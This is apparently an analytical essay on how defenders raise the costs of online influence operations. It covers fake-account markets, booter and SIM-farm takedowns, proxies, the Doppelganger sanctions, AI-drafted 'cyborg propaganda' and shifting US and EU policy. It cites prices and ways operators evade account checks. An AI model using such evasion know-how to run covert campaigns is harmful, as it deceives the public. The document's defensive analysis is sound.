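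When Twitter suspended fake accounts in bulk, sellers lost their stock but could easily make more. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and looked for patterns in their names and sign-up behaviour. Twitter then suspended several million accounts that fitted the patterns. Of 14,067 accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were suspended by the time they were delivered. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 54%, and prices hadn't noticeably risen. Only about six in every 100,000 suspended accounts seemed to be genuine, so the suspensions did little harm to honest users.

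Police have repeatedly tried to shut down booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, estimated how the earlier interventions affected the number of attacks, and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, did the same for the later ones:

| Intervention | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
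|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closed its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Police took down one large booter (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Police seized 15 domains (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seized 49 domains (December 2022) | −20% to −40% | Up to 6 weeks |
| Police seized 13 domains (May 2023) | No clear change | – |

The December 2022 seizures hit 48 of the largest booters. Of these, 25 came back, half within 19 hours, and most used nearly the same name. Vu and colleagues found that the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers found other sellers. Attacks often decline at Christmas, so the seizures may have achieved less than the table suggests.

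In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The operators had also started to move out of reach by using registrars outside the United States. American registrars supplied 88% of the domains seized the previous December but only 69% of those seized in May.

Some measures aimed at customers worked about as well and cost far less. Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people that these attacks are illegal. While the adverts ran, from December 2017 to June 2018, attacks on British targets stopped growing but attacks on American ones kept rising. *Booting the Booters* also cites a study of one large booter that PayPal cut off. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, although the booter probably stayed profitable.

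Defenders had the longest-lasting effect when they took away things that were slow to replace, such as a bank account or the forum where customers found sellers. Repeated removals helped when each replacement was expensive, but when a replacement cost a dollar, they mostly gave sellers practice at recovering. Casual customers also gave up more easily than people who made a living from the trade.

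Influence operations have no shoppers, so defenders can't disrupt them by getting banks to block card payments. Defenders have to find something else that operators can't quickly replace, and then watch for displacement, which is when a blocked operator moves to another tool, platform or supplier.

### Accounts

Phone checks used to make fake accounts expensive. In 2013, phone-verified Facebook and Gmail accounts cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts. Since then, vendors with banks of SIM cards have cut the price of a verification to about ten cents on many platforms.

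Stricter rules on SIM cards could restore some of that cost. At the average prices in the Cambridge index, verifying 1,000 accounts costs about $100 with British numbers and $4,930 with Japanese ones. Japan makes buyers show ID, but Russia does too, and a verification there costs only eight cents, so an ID rule evidently isn't enough by itself. Card prices and how strictly the rules are enforced probably matter too. Operators can also use numbers from a cheaper country, except on messaging apps where a foreign number would look suspicious.

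Requiring ID to register a SIM card lets a government connect a phone number to a name, which is hard on people with good reasons to stay anonymous and could endanger dissidents. An influence operator can evade the rule by paying somebody else to register the card.

Police can also seize the vendors' equipment. On 10 October 2025, Latvian police, working with Europol and three other countries, raided a network that rented out phone numbers. They arrested five people and seized 40,000 active SIM cards and about 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many cards. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links the network to more than 49 million accounts. The numbers belonged to people from over 80 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol*, and buyers used them to open fake accounts on social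 media and messaging platforms.

If buyers paid ten cents for each of those accounts, the network earned almost $5 million. At an assumed $2 each, replacing the 40,000 SIM cards would cost $80,000. To recover that over the next million verifications, a vendor would have to charge eight cents more for each, nearly doubling the price. Spread over another 49 million verifications, the increase would be less than a fifth of a cent. The arrests probably did more damage than the loss of the cards.

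The Cambridge index's published averages end in July 2025, too early to show whether prices rose after the raid. But there were other suppliers. American authorities had dismantled a SIM farm in New York a month before the raid, CPO Magazine notes. Police in Lithuania also raided a group that had allegedly travelled around Europe buying SIM cards in bulk from different phone companies, according to the Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. A strict rule in one country may just send such buyers to neighbouring countries.

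These raids were part of fraud cases. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports over 3,000 victims, who together lost several million euros. Few people who read a fake comment about an election will go to the police, so such raids tend to hurt influence operators only because they share suppliers with fraudsters.

The same is true of residential proxies, which hide where an operator's traffic comes from. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a proxy service that had used 19 million internet addresses. Many belonged to people who had installed a free VPN app without knowing that it routed other people's traffic through their computers. Prosecutors said the service's administrator had earned about $99 million. The service had shut down in 2022 and come back under another name.

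Platforms can block known proxy addresses, but they may also block legitimate users, because a flagged address may belong to a household with an infected computer. Blocking VPNs as well would shut out people in countries that censor the internet, who have no other way to reach the platform.

### Reach

Removing an account does the most damage when real people follow it. A disposable account on X costs about a cent, but Rybar's network used an account with over 600,000 followers. An operator would spend $1.65 million to gain 600,000 followers through advertising at $2.75 per click, the price the Social Design Agency seems to have paid, even if every click produced a follower. Platforms could therefore cost operators more by investigating a few popular accounts thoroughly than by deleting thousands with few followers.

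Honest users with large followings lose just as much when a platform removes their accounts by mistake. Some operators exploit this by trying to get platforms to silence their critics, as the Chinese police units did with mass complaints against one dissident. This tactic works better when platforms remove popular accounts quickly, without hearing from their owners. Removal also depends on the platform's willingness to act, which may limit its use against Rybar, whose main channel is on Telegram.

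The Social Design Agency kept advertising on Facebook after the European Union sanctioned it, even though advertising should be easier to control because the platform can ask who is paying. Checking advertisers' identities would add the price of a borrowed or stolen identity to each new advertising account. The Internet Research Agency was already using stolen identities in 2016, so these checks would mostly stop amateurs.

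New EU rules that require platforms to label political ads and disclose who paid for them took full effect in October 2025. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. This hurt honest advertisers first, because operators who disguise propaganda as news never declared it as political. New parties and small charities lost a cheap way to reach voters, while established politicians still had their existing followers.

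Platforms have the most control over pages that exist to earn advertising revenue, because the platforms pay them. They can cut off payments, as Visa and Mastercard did to spammers, without having to persuade a bank in another country. But AI has made this harder. A video with 21,000 views earns $21 if the platform pays $1 per thousand views. When such a video cost $20 to make, a platform only had to withhold payment for about one in twenty videos to make the business unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the platform has to withhold payment for more than nine in ten.

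Platforms could give operators more to lose by holding back earnings, as the spammers' banks did. If a platform paid new pages six months in arrears, the owner of a page earning $500 a month could lose $3,000 when investigators found that they had lied about their identity or location. Honest newcomers would also have to wait for their money, and those without savings might give up. The delay would not affect operators whose clients pay them directly.

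### Hired firms and the action against Doppelganger

Public exposure can destroy a firm that has respectable clients. In 2017 the British public relations company Bell Pottinger collapsed within months of being exposed for stirring up racial tension in a campaign for South Africa's Gupta family. Its trade association expelled it and other clients left. Exposure cost the defenders little and harmed the people responsible, and no government had to decide who could speak.

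Legal action can also impose costs, although a seller in Russia has little reason to worry about US enforcement. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission obtained a $2.5 million judgment, all but $250,000 of it suspended, against the owner of Devumi, which sold fake followers and views. In 2024 the commission adopted a rule against buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes.

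The Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, has faced more official action than most. In March 2024 the United States joined the EU in sanctioning it. That September the Justice Department seized 32 of Doppelganger's domains. Some imitated real outlets, such as *The Washington Post* and Fox News, and others belonged to outlets the operators had invented. The department argued that the operators had infringed trademarks and had broken sanctions law by paying for domains on behalf of sanctioned people.

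The seizure cost the agency very little directly. Even at $20 each, 32 new domains would cost $640, and booters typically had a replacement site running within hours of buying a domain. The sanctions didn't put the agency out of business either, since documents that Bloomberg reported show it planning new networks of websites. US disapproval gives its main client, the Russian government, no reason to drop it. The agency may even have gained, since Russian contractors use reports about their work as evidence of its impact.

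The action did more to help other defenders. The Justice Department published an affidavit containing some of the operators' planning notes, which let platforms and researchers check their suspicions against the operators' plans. Sanctions also give Western companies a legal reason to refuse the agency's business. A hosting provider has already blocked some of the agency's Wikipedia-style sites. An operator can find another host, but each move takes time, and the remaining hosts may be slower or more expensive.

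Closing a fake copy of a newspaper does almost no harm to legitimate speech. Taking down an outlet that publishes under its own name is harder to justify, even if it hides its funders, because a few honest contributors or readers may lose something they value. Such a takedown also gives other governments a precedent for seizing websites they dislike.

On the same day as the seizure, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. Cases like this may deter middlemen in the United States more than sanctions deter the Social Design Agency, because US courts can imprison people who live in the country.

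### Which measures trouble states?

If better SIM rules raised the price of a verification from ten cents to $5, an operator who needed 1,000 accounts would pay an extra $4,900. That is more than three times the cost of producing 10,000 reviewed posts in Musser's worked example, so it could easily stop a lone operator or make a small client look for something cheaper. But the Company, the former Prigozhin network, could have covered the increase with about half a day's spending on placed articles.

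Account checks, proxy limits and payment rules therefore mainly hinder small entrants. An exception is the operator who needs only a few accounts, such as the Kenyan user who wrote posts in batches of 50. Lawsuits also mainly affect small entrants, since a small firm in a country with working courts is much easier to sue than a government.

States have more trouble replacing things that take time or trust to build. Money can't immediately restore a channel's followers, and once editors discover that a journalist is invented, the state has to start again with another name. Editors could therefore hinder a state at almost no cost by insisting on a video call, or on speaking to someone who has met the writer. Either check would make it much harder to publish under invented names, as Bogus Bylines did. Writers in danger could still publish anonymously as long as an editor they trusted knew who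 they were.

### When the accounts belong to real people

As fake accounts become harder to run, operators have more reason to borrow real ones. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call one form of this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends out an instruction through an app, a model writes a different post for each supporter, and the supporters publish the posts from their own accounts. Phone and identity checks don't help, because every account belongs to a real person and the only thing hidden is that one organiser is behind all the posts. Searches for repeated wording also fail, since the model can imitate each person's usual style.

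This method is extremely cheap per post because each supporter reviews a post for free, whereas the reviewer accounts for most of the cost in Musser's equation. At one cent per draft, 5,000 different posts cost $50. The main expense is finding 5,000 willing people. Kunst and colleagues warn that organisers may get around this by encouraging users to report the political views of their friends and neighbours.

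Some of these tools already exist. Act.IL, an app that organised volunteers to spread political messages, ran until 2022. A newer product, LogiVote, writes unique comments for supporters to post, and journalists have confirmed that it has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Another company, Greenfly, advertises that customers can "synchronize an army of advocates". Marketing like this suggests that firms think there is demand, but it doesn't show how many people use the tools or whether their posts persuade anyone.

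The practice has a reasonable defence. Political parties have always given volunteers things to say, and trade unions exist because people have more power when they act together. AI can help someone who holds a view but struggles to express it, especially in a second language. In a dictatorship, posting at the same moment as thousands of others is safer than posting first.

Kunst and colleagues think this defence holds only under certain conditions. Poor groups would need the same access to the tools as rich ones, users would have to know who was behind an instruction and be able to change the text meaningfully, and the organiser would have to be publicly identifiable. They argue that the commercial tools meet none of these conditions. That seems too sweeping for some of the tools, since a user can usually edit a post before publishing it, but the audience rarely learns who wrote the first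 draft.

Existing rules mostly fail to cover the practice. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed. Researchers who traced Meta's policy on coordinated deception found that the company had gradually narrowed it to focus on "adversarial threat actors", which leaves out many domestic campaigns.

Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the organiser instead of the volunteers. An app would have to register as a political committee and disclose its funding if it wrote or selected the posts, directed when they were sent and to whom, and took money from a political actor for doing so. This is the most promising of their proposals because these apps recruit openly, often through app stores, and so have more to lose than a hidden network. But a foreign state could ignore the rule and organise people in private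 chat groups. The paperwork would also burden a local campaign more than a national party with lawyers.

Platforms could instead limit how quickly people can post text from such an app. But this would also slow down people who depend on AI to write because of a disability or limited English, and an organiser could get around the limit by telling supporters to copy and paste.

### Who is still defending?

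The US government gave up much of its role in countering foreign influence operations in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information about foreign operations with platforms. She also limited criminal charges against unregistered foreign agents to conduct that resembles traditional espionage, which weakened the threat of prosecution for hired middlemen. In April, the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to shrink her office and move the work of its Foreign Malign Influence Center into other units.

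Supporters of the closures argue that a government shouldn't help decide what its citizens can read. When officials report lawful posts to a company they also regulate, the company may feel it has to act. The Global Engagement Center had also funded organisations whose ratings of news outlets could cost American publishers advertising revenue. The best-known case is from October 2020, when Twitter blocked and Facebook restricted a *New York Post* story based on emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. The laptop was real, but the FBI had been warning platforms to expect Russian leaks before the election.

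Critics reply that Americans also have an interest in knowing when a foreign intelligence service is posing as their neighbours, and that often only a government can find this out. Congress could have banned officials from discussing Americans' posts with platforms while still letting them share the addresses of Russian servers. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the main court case on this issue, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether officials had coerced the platforms.

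The critics are right that the closures went further than the complaint about domestic speech required. But the laptop case shows that work on foreign interference is hard to separate from work on domestic speech, because a warning about foreign hackers led companies to restrict a true story in an American newspaper. A narrower unit that published its warnings would have been easier to hold to account than one that gave them privately.

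Over the same period, platforms reduced moderation and made it harder for outsiders to investigate. X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread. Public exposure depends on this kind of access, and exposure was one of the cheapest ways to raise a commercial firm's costs.

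The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case into whether Meta was doing enough about deceptive advertising and coordinated campaigns. The Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, €120 million against X.

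The Commission fined X for selling a "verified" badge without establishing who owned the account, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and putting up barriers to researchers. All three make influence operations easier to hide, but the Commission didn't penalise X for hosting any particular operation. This approach carries less risk to speech, since a company can comply without removing any posts. The US government still objected to European regulation as censorship, and that month it barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the country.

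Access to data under the act has been slow. Researchers have had a right to publicly available data since 2023, but platforms have delayed or refused requests. A procedure for requesting non-public data only began working in October 2025. Kunst and colleagues point out that the rules don't explicitly guarantee access to the timing of posts or the connections between accounts, which investigators would need to uncover a campaign run through real people. Researchers also have to specify what they want in advance, which is difficult when they don't know what a platform holds.
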